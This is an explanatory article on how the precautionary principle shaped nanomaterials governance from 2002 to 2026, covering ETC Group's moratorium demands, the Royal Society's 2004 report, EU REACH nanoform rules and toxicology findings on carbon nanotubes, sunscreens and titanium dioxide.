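# The precautionary principle in nanomaterials governance and its lessons for AI

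## Nanomaterials, precaution and the call for a moratorium, 2002–2003

The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding what to do about a possible harm while the science is unsettled. From 2002 onwards, campaigners, scientists, companies and governments argued over how to apply it to engineered nanomaterials, which are materials deliberately made with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Manufacturers were already putting these materials into sunscreens, tennis rackets and car fuel lines, but toxicologists had hardly begun to test them. Writers on artificial intelligence have since cited the episode as a precedent, some for precaution and some against it.

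### Why size can change toxicity

Manufacturers want nanomaterials because a familiar substance can behave differently when its particles are very small. Zinc oxide, a white sunscreen ingredient, turns transparent at the nanoscale but still blocks ultraviolet light. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering gave two reasons for such changes in their 2004 report *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. Small particles have more surface area for the same mass, and at these sizes quantum effects begin to alter a material's optical, electrical and magnetic properties. The extra surface area bears most directly on toxicity.

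One gram of a solid of density ρ, divided into equal spheres of diameter d, has a total surface area of 6/(ρd) and contains 6/(πρd³) particles. Reducing the diameter 100-fold, from 1 micrometre (1,000 nanometres) to 10 nanometres, therefore increases the surface area 100 times and the number of particles 100³, or a million, times. For a substance with a density of about four grams per cubic centimetre, close to that of titanium dioxide, the surface area of one gram grows from 1.5 square metres (a large desk) to 150 (the floor of a good-sized house). The mass and chemical formula stay the same, so a safety limit based only on mass does not account for these changes.

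Reactions between a solid and its surroundings happen at the surface, so more surface usually means more reactivity. Some substances that are inert in bulk react readily as nanoparticles. Titanium dioxide nanoparticles, for example, can produce free radicals under ultraviolet light, which are unstable fragments of molecules that damage cells. A coating can raise or lower this reactivity, which is why some sunscreen makers coat their particles. The academies thought nanoparticles were likely to penetrate cells more easily than larger particles do, and they expected at least some manufactured nanoparticles to be more toxic, gram for gram, than larger particles of the same chemical.

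Hazard is a material's capacity to harm, exposure is contact with the material, and risk combines the two. A carbon nanotube fixed inside the frame of a tennis racket may be as hazardous as a loose one and still pose almost no risk to the player. The academies were therefore concerned almost entirely with free particles. In 2004 they found that people were exposed to free manufactured particles only in some workplaces, including university laboratories, and through a small number of cosmetics.

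### Three strengths of precaution, and the opposite defaults

When knowledge is this incomplete, what a government should do depends on which version of the precautionary principle it adopts. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kaivanto (2025) notes more than twenty definitions and focuses on three, ordered from least to most strict.

The standard statement of weak precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", but it does little more. It does not specify who has to prove what, and the words "cost-effective" allow a government to decline a measure whose cost is out of proportion to the protection it provides.

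Strong precaution dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network gathered 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. A consortium of North American environmental organisations had founded the network in 1994. The resulting *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for protective measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible, and does not mention cost. The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof," but the statement does not specify how much proof would be enough.

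The super-strong version does specify it. In *Cloning*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Blackwelder (2002) wrote that when an activity carries a risk of significant damage whose nature or likelihood is scientifically uncertain, decision-makers should prevent it "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur." Brent Blackwelder was president of Friends of the Earth, the American environmental organisation, and the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-541*, presents his prepared statement as the organisation's testimony. His subject was human cloning, not nanomaterials, and he put the principle more loosely in his spoken remarks ("We have got to know what we are doing"). Kaivanto points out that the written sentence, read literally, requires a degree of certainty that no court asks for.

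The three versions differ in how they weigh two possible mistakes. A regulator can restrict something safe, which is a false alarm, or permit something harmful, which is a missed harm. If a missed harm would be twenty times as bad as a false alarm, restriction is the better choice once the probability of harm passes 1 in 21, a little under 5 percent. Kaivanto argues that weak precaution is compatible with this kind of calculation because it considers both mistakes. Blackwelder's sentence is incompatible with it, because if no downside of restriction can ever outweigh the harm, the threshold falls to zero and any risk that science has not ruled out justifies a ban.

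Permissionless innovation, a term that the American policy writer Adam Thierer popularised, is the opposite default, under which people may try new technologies and deal with problems as they appear, unless someone makes a convincing case in advance that serious harm will follow. Under the innovation principle, which an industry group in the EU has promoted since 2013, lawmakers would fully assess how any measure affects innovation. On a modest reading, this only means taking into account the losses from false alarms, though some critics see it as an attempt by corporate lobbyists to neutralise precaution.

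### What ETC Group asked for

The nanomaterials dispute began with a meeting in Washington in March 2002. Barbara Karn, who directed nanotechnology research at the US Environmental Protection Agency, had invited scientists from Rice University in Texas to discuss what nanoparticles might do in the environment. One of them, the engineer Mark Wiesner, told officials that living cells take up nanomaterials and that the materials had accumulated in the livers of laboratory animals. He wondered whether carbon nanotubes were "the next best thing to sliced bread or the next asbestos".

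A trade journal reported the meeting, and ETC Group took up the report. ETC Group was a campaign organisation based in Winnipeg, with seven employees and an annual budget of about $525,000, according to a New York Times story that the Taipei Times carried in February 2003. People in the industry knew the group because it had campaigned against Monsanto and other chemical companies in the 1990s over crops with sterile seeds.

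ETC Group went on to make two demands, which its critics sometimes conflated. The first appeared in the group's *No Small Matter!* (summer 2002), shortly before heads of state met in Johannesburg for a summit on sustainable development. It asked them to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, which would not have closed any laboratories, and to start a worldwide evaluation of the technology.

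ETC Group made the second demand in January 2003, when it launched *The Big Down*, an 80-page report, at the World Social Forum in Brazil. The report repeated the call to halt commercial production. It also said that molecular manufacturing, the idea of building large objects atom by atom, possibly with nanoscale robots that copy themselves, "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment. No one could do molecular manufacturing in 2003, and many scientists thought no one ever would.

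In 2002 ETC Group had called for a halt in factories, but in April 2003 it blurred its own distinction between factories and laboratories. *No Small Matter II* (ETC Group, 2003) called for an immediate halt to the use of synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories until researchers agreed on "best practices" for handling them. It also called on governments to urgently consider extending the halt to products that bring nanoparticles into contact with the skin, lungs or digestive system.

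### The evidence behind the call

At first, ETC Group had little beyond the liver findings to suggest harm. These showed that particles get into animals and stay there, which is a reason to look for injury but not evidence of it. Wiesner's warning about the food chain was conditional. He said there would be an entry point if bacteria could take up the particles. ETC Group also pointed out that a gram of catalyst in 10-nanometre particles is about 100 times as reactive as the same gram in 1-micrometre particles, which matches the ratio of surfaces calculated above. This, too, is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of injury. Vicki Colvin, who led the Rice centre, said that her colleagues had been "stunned" to find no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials.

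By April 2003, three animal studies had tested the toxicity of carbon nanotubes, and their results conflicted. Researchers in Warsaw put nanotubes into the windpipes of guinea pigs, found nothing wrong after four weeks and concluded that working with the material was unlikely to carry any health risk. A NASA team found its nanotubes more toxic than quartz dust, which causes the lung disease silicosis. A DuPont team found them less toxic than quartz, with effects that seemed to lessen after two months. All three teams placed the material directly in the airways instead of letting the animals breathe it, and none followed the animals beyond 90 days.

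ETC Group also asked Vyvyan Howard, a toxicologist at the University of Liverpool, to review the literature. He concluded that very small particles can enter the body through the lungs, the gut and the skin, and that their size seemed to matter considerably more than their composition. Most of the data came from studies of air pollution, however, and ETC Group acknowledged that some scientists thought it wrong to extend those results to particles that manufacturers design and control.

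The complaint about regulation was better supported. ETC Group argued that no government had specific rules for nanoparticles and that regulators required no new tests if they had already approved the same substance in a larger form. It could cite decisions on titanium dioxide in sunscreens. The US Food and Drug Administration had ruled that the very fine form used in transparent sunscreens was a "specific grade" of an approved ingredient, not a new one, and an EU scientific committee had declared titanium dioxide safe in sunscreens whatever the particle size. The group saw the same inconsistency it remembered from the fight over genetically modified crops, when companies had presented a product as novel to get a patent and as familiar to avoid special oversight.

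In *The Big Down*, ETC Group wrote that governments must act before scientists are certain of harm, and that the proponent of a technology "bears the burden of proof". This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, close to the Wingspread wording. It was not the super-strong form, at least for nanomaterials, because researchers could meet the condition for lifting the moratorium. Pat Mooney, the group's executive director, said that the moratorium might be short if scientists agreed on safety protocols and governments agreed on oversight. But the same report lists "laws" of technology, the first of which holds that a society needs a full human generation to understand what a new technology does, so readers in industry could reasonably doubt that the pause would be brief.

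### The first replies

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted molecular nanotechnology and tried to prepare society for it, covered the 2002 communiqué in a news item titled *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*. The item appeared under the mocking label "from the ban-it-first-ask-questions-later dept."

*The Big Down* drew fuller responses. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that officials and observers thought it raised important questions but was flawed. Mihail Roco, who ran the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, said that his organisation was already dealing with the concerns and that "there is no proof it will lead to a catastrophe." He and Mooney disagreed more about the burden of proof than about any fact. In August 2002, months before the report came out, Kevin Ausman of the Rice centre had complained that ETC Group picked out some of his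 colleagues' points and dropped the scientific basis for them. But he also told the New York Times that ETC Group was the first nonscientific group to take up the toxicity of nanomaterials.

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, wanted regulators to judge nanomaterials by their characteristics rather than by how they are made. He dismissed the proposed halt to molecular manufacturing as "like calling for a moratorium on faster-than-light travel".

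The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003), a press release from a policy group in New York, took molecular manufacturing more seriously and reached the opposite conclusion from ETC Group's. The Center warned that a global ban would make nobody safer because it would drive research underground and could create "a dangerous and unstable black market". This warning is persuasive for a technology that a laboratory might develop in secret and that would give its owner great power, but much less so for a pause in selling new sunscreen ingredients. The release also opened by condemning a halt to *all* nanotechnology research, which *The Big Down* had not proposed. It was fairer in criticising ETC Group for lumping together technologies so different that governments would have to analyse and administer them separately.

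Critics also challenged the April demand directly, arguing that if laboratories could not use nanoparticles, no one could find out whether they were safe. ETC Group answered that the pause need last only until scientists had settled on safe working practices. The reply was coherent, but in making it the group conceded that the testing had to go on. When Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute questioned the strategy of calling for a moratorium, Mooney told her, "It gets people's attention."

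### Grey goo

A different fear, "grey goo", got the most attention. In this scenario, self-copying nanoscale machines escape control and consume the living world for raw material. The idea goes back to K. Eric Drexler, the theorist of molecular manufacturing and co-founder of the Foresight Institute, and ETC Group reprinted his arithmetic. If a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, ten hours allow 36 doublings, which produce 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion, machines. By Drexler's figures, they would outweigh the Earth within two days.

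The multiplication is right, but the grey goo scenario also needs a machine that can copy itself from whatever lies around it, and an unbroken supply of energy and materials. Richard Smalley, the Rice chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought such a machine was impossible because placing every atom individually "would require magic fingers". Drexler and his colleagues published detailed rebuttals. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had meanwhile introduced a wide public to swarms of killer nanomachines. Mooney feared "green goo", meaning engineered microorganisms that reproduce out of control, and was not especially worried about grey goo. Ausman considered green goo science fiction too.

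In 2004 the academies rejected a general moratorium and found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. None of the industrial representatives they met had raised the subject. The academies did not declare the machines impossible, and the question remains open. The problem profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* gives one researcher's guess, Snodin's, of a 20 to 70 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle.

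The toxicity question was different from the fear of grey goo. The materials already existed, people were rubbing some of them into their skin, and a well-funded laboratory could measure their effects on the lungs. Halting research would at least address the fear of grey goo directly, because the invention itself would be the danger. But the danger of toxic particles comes from exposure, and research is needed to learn which ones to keep out of products such as sunscreen.

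## From the Royal Society report to binding EU rules, 2004–2020

The British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in June 2003, five months after ETC Group launched *The Big Down*. The academies published their report in July 2004. They saw "no case for the moratorium" on making nanomaterials in laboratories or factories, provided that governments supplied the regulation and research the report described. A few of the report's 21 recommendations would have stopped particular uses of nanoparticles immediately.

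### Targeted precaution

The academies reasoned that tests on a larger form of a chemical don't show whether its nanoparticles are safe. Their main concern was free particles, so they proposed restrictions for the few places where people or wildlife would come into contact with such particles, rather than for every nanomaterial.

The academies' strictest recommendation, R5, concerned environmental clean-up. Free nanoparticles were being tested as a treatment for polluted sites, which meant releasing them deliberately, and there was almost no research on how they behave in soil and water or whether they build up in food chains. The academies wanted this use banned until research had shown that the potential benefits outweighed the potential risks. As in the Wingspread Statement, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use the particles. But showing that potential benefits outweigh potential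 risks is much easier than showing an absence of harm, which is Blackwelder's test.

R12 dealt with consumer products. At the time, a cosmetics company in the EU could use most ingredients without prior approval, as long as it declared the finished product safe. The academies wanted a scientific committee to fully assess the safety of any nanoparticle ingredient before it went into a product, and the label to disclose it. In effect, this was a small moratorium that regulators would lift one ingredient at a time. Titanium dioxide would have passed immediately because the EU's committee had already cleared it, but zinc oxide would have had to wait because the committee had too little information.

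Under R10, chemicals regulators would treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new substance, so its maker would have to submit new safety data. R3 called for a research centre to study toxicity, exposure and accumulation in living things, at a cost of £5–6 million a year for ten years. The restrictions were provisional, and they depended most on this centre because regulators would need research to decide when to lift a restriction or make it permanent.

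### What the British government did

Government departments reviewed their own regulations and published the results, and ministers paid for some public dialogue. They created a coordination group of officials instead of the research centre, and relied mainly on scientists applying for ordinary research grants. They also pledged £4 million for methods of measuring and characterising nanoparticles.

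The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006) is a joint response by both academies, issued that October, to an official review of progress. The academies were "seriously concerned" about how little anyone had learned of the effects on health and the environment, and they thought Britain had lost the lead it gained by commissioning the first report. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, agreed that its exposure limits might be wrong for nanoparticles. It said it had too little data to know whether to lower them, or by how much, and the government was not adequately funding the research that regulators needed.

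Ministers had endorsed the precautionary approach behind R5, but their legal review then found that regulators could not prohibit a release of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm. The government therefore relied on companies to refrain voluntarily from such releases, which is roughly the outcome that Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration warns against.

In 2004 the academies mistakenly believed that European cosmetics contained little zinc oxide in nanoparticle form. By 2006 the EU's committee was pointing out that very fine zinc oxide was widely used in European sunscreens. More than three years after the committee first asked for additional safety data, manufacturers had apparently not sent them. The academies also knew of no progress on labelling.

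### Why a change of size escaped the law

Suppose a company began selling titanium dioxide as a nanoparticle powder in 2006. Regulators first had to determine whether the substance was legally new, so they checked EINECS, an inventory of chemicals already on the European market by 1981. EINECS identifies substances by chemistry, not by particle size, so titanium dioxide counted as an existing substance at any diameter and the company did not have to notify it as new. Fullerenes were not in the inventory, so a company selling them had to submit information on hazard, exposure and risk management.

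The law also based testing requirements on mass. REACH, the EU regulation that requires makers and importers of chemicals to register them with safety data, was then close to adoption and set the threshold at one tonne a year. The academies expected most nanomaterials to fall below that in the short term, including some of industrial importance, such as quantum dots, which are semiconductor particles that emit light of a chosen colour. A threshold in tonnes also does not account for smaller particles having more surface area per tonne.

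Even a company that made more than a tonne could register its nanoparticles using test results from larger particles of the same chemical. So a nanomaterial might reach the market without any test of the form that people would breathe in or rub on their skin.

European lawmakers had ample warning of these gaps. The academies pointed them out in 2004 and again in October 2006, and a European Parliament committee suggested treating nanoparticles as new substances. But the member states had agreed on a text in June 2006 with no special provisions for nanomaterials, and REACH became law that December without any.

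### Voluntary schemes and the DuPont framework

Britain and the United States first asked companies for data. The British environment department, Defra, ran a voluntary reporting scheme from September 2006 to September 2008 and received about a dozen submissions. The academies had supported the scheme, but Defra did not follow their advice to make it compulsory quickly if few companies took part.

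The US Environmental Protection Agency opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008 and closed it at the end of 2009. In a January 2009 interim report, the agency counted submissions from 29 companies and other organisations on 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to the more demanding part of the programme, which involved producing new test data. The agency estimated that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had gone unreported.

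The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a private alternative, the Nano Risk Framework, in June 2007. A company following it would describe a material and its intended use, then profile the material's properties, hazards and likely exposures from manufacture to disposal. It would evaluate the risks, choose controls, record its decision and revisit that decision as new information arrived. Where data were missing, the company would assume a reasonable worst case.

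A coalition of trade unions and campaign groups had already rejected the draft in an open letter that April. Its members included ETC Group, Friends of the Earth and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade-union federation. They thought a company and one sympathetic campaign group were taking over decisions that belonged to governments and the public, and they expected industry to use a voluntary scheme to delay compulsory rules. Toxicology played little part in their objection. They had declined to help improve the draft because taking part would have lent it legitimacy.

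The low turnout in both government schemes supports their view of voluntary reporting, but it does not show that the framework was useless. After DuPont applied the framework to iron nanoparticles for cleaning groundwater, it decided not to use them on its own sites until it knew more about what became of them. That is close to what R5 would have required, but nobody could hold a less careful company to the same standard.

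The American agency made reporting compulsory in 2017. By May 2025 it had received 90 notifications, according to the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026). That total excludes materials that companies had already declared as new chemicals. The agency has reviewed almost 300 such declarations since 2005 and has allowed manufacture under conditions such as protective equipment for workers and no releases into surface water.

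### The argument in Brussels

In June 2008 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, concluded that existing legislation covered the risks of nanomaterials in principle. It expected to deal with most remaining problems through guidance and better implementation. Cefic, the European chemical industry association, also considered REACH adequate and objected to singling out substances because of their size.

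The Parliament's environment committee disagreed. Its draft resolution, by the Swedish Green member Carl Schlyter, called on the Commission to apply the principle "no data, no market" to all uses of nanomaterials in products that might affect health, safety or the environment. REACH already applied this principle to chemicals in general. For nanomaterials, it would have come close to ETC Group's moratorium on commercial production, because so few manufacturers had data on the nanoscale form.

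The full Parliament softened that demand. In a non-binding resolution adopted on 24 April 2009 by 362 votes to 4, with 5 abstentions, members asked the Commission to review all relevant legislation within two years "to ensure safety" in the same range of uses. They also challenged the Commission's central claim, asking how existing law could be said to cover risks that regulators had neither the data nor the methods to assess.

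The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution on regulatory aspects of nanomaterials* (2009) was conciliatory. The Commission promised to report on its review in 2011, propose changes where necessary and develop a definition of nanomaterials. But Parliament wanted labels to name every nanomaterial ingredient, dangerous or not, while the Commission thought labels were for hazards and risks. Parliament got its way on cosmetics under a regulation adopted later in 2009. Since July 2013, nine years after the academies recommended disclosure, manufacturers have had to put the word "nano" beside nanomaterial ingredients in cosmetics.

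The Commission published its definition of a nanomaterial in October 2011. A material qualifies if at least half of its particles, by number rather than mass, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The review followed in October 2012, a year late. The Commission still considered REACH the best framework available and thought nanomaterials were like other chemicals in that some are toxic and some are not. But it now accepted that REACH needed more specific requirements for them, and planned to add these to the regulation's technical annexes.

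### The nanoform rules

Six more years passed before the Commission adopted those requirements. Meanwhile, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which administers REACH, tried to obtain the information under the existing text. It asked companies that had registered titanium dioxide for details of its nanoforms, the term in EU chemicals law for forms of a substance that meet the definition of a nanomaterial. The companies appealed, and the agency's Board of Appeal annulled the request. The ruling, announced in March 2017 in ECHA's *Board of Appeal decision in an appeal concerning the registration requirements* (2017), showed that existing law was insufficient, at least for finding out what was on the market.

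Regulation 2018/1881, which the Commission adopted in December 2018, closed most of this gap from 1 January 2020. Companies must now describe the nanoforms they make or import, including particle size, shape and surface treatment, and provide safety information that applies to those forms. They may group similar nanoforms into a set if they can justify treating them together. Old test results from larger particles no longer suffice unless the company can show they are relevant.

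This falls short of R10 in one respect, because a nanoform still does not count as a new substance and the one-tonne threshold remains. A company counts all forms of a substance together toward that threshold, so one that makes 50 tonnes of ordinary titanium dioxide and 200 kilograms of a nanoform must report the nanoform. A company whose entire output is 200 kilograms of quantum dots does not have to register them.

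The rules began to apply fifteen years and five months after the academies' recommendation in July 2004. Scientific uncertainty explains some of the delay, since regulators needed a definition and suitable test methods. It explains less of the more than seven years after October 2012, by which time the Commission had accepted that REACH needed specific requirements.

### Compliance since 2020

Few companies were ready. Bergeson and Hutton (2020) reported in *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* that ECHA had received 95 submissions covering 36 substances by late February 2020. Those 36 were 12 percent of the roughly 300 substances ECHA had expected based on the French and Belgian national inventories and an EU catalogue of cosmetic ingredients. Half of the dossiers failed the technical completeness check. According to the Nanotechnology Industries Association (2020), the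 reasons ranged from basic administrative mistakes to poor justifications for grouping nanoforms. ECHA reminded companies that selling a nanomaterial within the scope of REACH without a valid registration was illegal.

The figures improved over the year. The Nanotechnology Industries Association reported that by November companies had submitted 157 dossiers for 60 substances, and that 140 of the dossiers were complete. The estimate of 300 was in dispute. Eurocolour, which represents European pigment makers, examined 151 pigments and dyes on ECHA's list and argued that 50 did not belong there. Even if removing all 50 cut the expected total to 250, the 60 registered substances would be only 24 percent of it.

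The completeness check establishes only that a company has supplied the required items, not that the science in them is sound, so a complete dossier can still be inadequate. ECHA examines the content in separate compliance checks, which started slowly. It sent its first draft decisions on sets of similar nanoforms in the second quarter of 2022, for carbon nanotubes, silica and titanium dioxide. ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check of a set of nanoforms* (2023), a binding order for missing information on multi-walled carbon nanotubes, followed on 30 November 2023, almost four years after the rules began to apply.

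German authorities reviewed the first five years and called the rules a good first step. But many dossiers still lacked the required data, according to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025). The defects the authorities listed, as summarised by the OECD, include test methods that are missing or unsuited to nanoforms. Companies often leave old dossiers unrevised, and ECHA has examined only a few. Grouping has proved too complicated for companies to apply with confidence. A loophole also exempts downstream users, the businesses that buy chemicals to use in their own products, from registering nanoforms they make from ordinary materials.

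Pigment manufacturers dispute much of this. Eurocolour and the German pigment makers' association VdMi (2025) maintain that the dossiers are complete and prove the materials safe. They argue that many pigments have contained nanoscale particles for decades or even centuries, and became "nanomaterials" only when the EU wrote a definition. In their view, earlier studies therefore tested the same particles that the law now calls nanoforms, and repeating those studies would kill animals for little new knowledge. They also doubt that downstream users create nanoforms by accident, because breaking particles down that far takes extremely high energy.

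The point about old studies is sound when a manufacturer can show that its product has not changed. It helps little with materials such as carbon nanotubes, which have no such history. The associations also represent companies that would pay for further tests. The two sides largely agree on grouping. Both find the present system too complicated, and ECHA began work on enforceable criteria for it only in August 2023.

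Germany sent its proposals to Brussels in time for a planned overhaul of REACH. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a first version of the overhaul in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose an overhaul. The chemical industry was struggling with high energy costs and foreign competition and wanted stable rules, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026).

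The Commission can still amend the annexes without a full legislative procedure, as it did for the nanoform rules in 2018. That could be enough to update the definition and simplify grouping. Germany's remedy for the downstream loophole would need a new article in the main text of REACH, which the Commission has ruled out reopening during its current term.

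## What evidence and the courts showed about the early warnings, 2004–2026

While European institutions argued over what companies should report, toxicologists were testing the materials. Some of the early warnings held up well and others poorly, depending on the material, its exact shape and how it entered the body.

### Carbon nanotubes and the asbestos comparison

In 2002, Mark Wiesner asked whether carbon nanotubes might be the next asbestos, largely because of their appearance. Nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of carbon, and multi-walled ones are several tubes nested inside each other. Like asbestos fibres, they are thin, long and durable. The academies made the same comparison in 2004.

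Much of the harm from asbestos comes from its shape. Thin fibres travel deep into the lungs, and some reach the lining of the chest. Cells called macrophages engulf and remove foreign particles, but they cannot stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres, according to *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*. The failed attempt, known as frustrated phagocytosis, causes inflammation. Persistent inflammation can contribute to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining that occurs mainly in people exposed to asbestos.

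If length was the cause, only long nanotubes should act like asbestos. Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested this in 2008, in an experiment that *Mesothelioma* (Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac, 2009) describes in detail. They injected 50 micrograms of material into each mouse's abdominal cavity, as a stand-in for the chest cavity, and looked for damage after 24 hours and after seven days.

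| Material injected | Length | Inflammation and granulomas |
|---|---|---|
| Short nanotubes | 1–5 µm | No |
| Tangled nanotubes | 5–20 µm | No |
| Long nanotubes (Mitsui) | 24% longer than 15 µm | Yes |
| Long nanotubes (University of Manchester) | 84% longer than 15 µm | Yes |
| Short asbestos | 4.5% longer than 15 µm | No |
| Long asbestos | 50.4% longer than 15 µm | Yes |
| Carbon black | Grains, not fibres | No |

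Granulomas are clusters of immune cells that form around material the body cannot remove. The short tubes and the carbon black did no comparable damage, so carbon itself was not the cause. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues point out in *Nanotechnology*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, that the water-soluble components of the nanotubes caused no significant inflammation either. This is evidence against metal residues from manufacturing, which some researchers had suspected.

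The experiment ended too early to show cancer. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* notes that it did not test whether the inflammation would persist and progress to mesothelioma. Injection also bypasses the defences of the nose and airways. Chemistry World's *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk* reported at the time that nobody knew whether breathing in typical amounts could harm workers.

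Other experiments did find tumours. A Japanese team produced mesotheliomas in mice with 3 milligrams of nanotubes per animal, 60 times the Edinburgh dose, but the mice were from a strain genetically prone to cancer. Another team injected 240 micrograms into each of seven ordinary rats, and six developed mesothelioma. A third study injected rats with up to 20 milligrams and found no mesothelioma after two years, but its nanotubes were less than a micrometre long, so that outcome would be expected from the Edinburgh result.

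In 2014 a larger rat study, *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection*, found tumours in 40 to 100 percent of the animals in every nanotube group. According to the paper, the data could not be used to assess risk because there were no cancer data on rats that had inhaled the tubes. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported that rats that inhaled one commercial product, MWNT-7, for two years developed lung cancers but not mesothelioma.

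In March 2022, the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee supported a German proposal to classify the tubes. The European Commission's *ANNEX to the Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2024) classifies certain multi-walled tubes as presumed human carcinogens by inhalation. The classification covers tubes at least 5 micrometres long, from 30 nanometres to just under 3 micrometres in diameter, and more than three times as long as they are wide. Suppliers have had to apply it since 1 May 2026, eighteen years after the Edinburgh experiment. It requires warnings but does not ban the tubes.

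The industry group JBCE, which represents Japanese companies in Europe, objected that the entry covers too much. Its *Proposal for appropriate geometric criteria and harmonized classification of MWC(N)T* (2023) argued that tubes longer than 50 micrometres do not reach the air sacs of the lungs, that tubes thicker than 150 nanometres are less toxic, and that many tubes are neither rigid nor straight. JBCE wanted officials to list only MWNT-7, as a suspected carcinogen, and to declare every other multi-walled tube non-carcinogenic. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had also singled out MWNT-7 in 2014, but it had found the evidence on other tubes inadequate and had not declared them harmless. Declaring them non-carcinogenic is also hard to reconcile with the 2014 rat study, in which several kinds of tailor-made tube caused tumours.

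The argument about fibre length is stronger when it concerns exposure. The Nanotechnology Industries Association accepts the classification but wants any further restriction under REACH to cover only fibres from 5 to just under 100 micrometres long, which it considers most relevant to inhalation. Classification is based on hazard, whereas a restriction is supposed to manage risk, so their limits can differ.

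A newer experiment supports the lower limit on diameter. A tube's stiffness rises with the fourth power of its diameter, so a 60-nanometre tube is about 16 times as stiff as a 30-nanometre one, and thin tubes tend to curl up. For *Impact of carbon-based fibers morphologies on their carcinogenic potential* (2026), Wagner, Schulz and colleagues injected groups of 50 rats with asbestos or carbon nanotubes and followed them for up to two years. Asbestos caused mesothelioma in 17 of 50 rats. Among rats given tubes averaging 30 nanometres in diameter, there was one case at ten times the number of fibres and two at the lower dose. There was no clear carcinogenic effect from tubes of 10 or 20 nanometres. Single-walled nanotubes, which the EU entry does not cover, were followed by four cases at the higher dose, possibly because they stick together in stiffer bundles.

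The asbestos warning was therefore right about some nanotubes but not all. A moratorium on every new nanomaterial would have stopped the dangerous nanotubes, along with many materials that have shown no asbestos-like effects.

### Sunscreens

In 2006, Friends of the Earth groups in Australia and the United States began campaigning against nanoparticles in sunscreens and cosmetics. They warned that the particles might pass through the skin and damage living cells, and called for a halt to sales until companies had shown the products were safe. The Australian group later published guides to brands it believed were free of nanoparticles.

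Titanium dioxide can produce free radicals, so the hazard was plausible, but it was doubtful that the particles reached living cells. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates most sunscreens there, reviewed the research several times and concluded that titanium dioxide and zinc oxide particles stay on the surface of the skin and in its dead outer layer. The EU's scientific committee on consumer safety cleared nanoscale zinc oxide for use on the skin in 2012 and titanium dioxide in 2013, at concentrations up to 25 percent. It did not clear sprays that could carry the particles into the lungs.

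Brian Gulson of Macquarie University and colleagues added a rare isotope of zinc to sunscreen, had volunteers wear it on a Sydney beach for five days, and found traces of the isotope in their blood and urine. The amounts were tiny compared with the zinc already in the body, and the test could not distinguish whole particles from dissolved zinc.

The campaign may also have done some harm. In an Australian government poll of about 1,000 people in early 2012, roughly a third had heard that nanoparticles in sunscreen might be risky. Of those, 13 percent (about 4 percent of everyone polled) said this made them less likely to use any sunscreen. That is worrying in a country with so much skin cancer, but the poll did not measure whether anyone actually used less sunscreen or got burned.

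Friends of the Earth replied that it had never advised people to go without sunscreen. It recommended products without nanoparticles, along with hats, clothing and shade, and blamed the government for not requiring labels that would let people choose. The reply describes the group's advice fairly, but it doesn't show what people took from the campaign, since someone who remembers the warning may forget the list of approved brands.

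If events had followed the same timetable, the academies' 2004 proposal would have kept nanoscale zinc oxide out of European cosmetics for eight years, though it would also have given manufacturers more reason to submit their data quickly. Other sunscreen ingredients were available during that time.

### Titanium dioxide in food and in the air

The EU made two separate decisions about titanium dioxide in other uses, one concerning what people swallow and the other what they breathe.

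Titanium dioxide, used as the food additive E171, whitens sweets, sauces and pastries. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider E171 safe, because it could not rule out that the particles damage DNA. The Commission banned the additive in January 2022, and the transition period ended that August. The authority had found that the evidence no longer supported a safe daily intake, although it had not shown that E171 harmed anyone. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to keep the additive.

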